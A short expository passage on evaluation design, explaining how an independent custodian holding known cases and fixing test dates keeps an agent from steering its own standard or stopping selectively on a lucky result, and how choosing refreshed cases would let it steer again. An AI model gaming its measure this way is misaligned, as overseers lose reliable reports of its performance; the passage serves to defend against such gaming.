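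Steering and selective stopping are easier to prevent together. If a custodian holds the known cases and sets the test dates before the agent starts, the agent can't change the standard or wait for a lucky result. But the known cases also need refinement. Cases from last year's clients may hold an assistant to tastes that this year's clients don't share, and a staged system would then reject an evaluator that had correctly adjusted to the change. Someone has to keep adding recent cases, and if the agent chooses them, it can steer its measure again.
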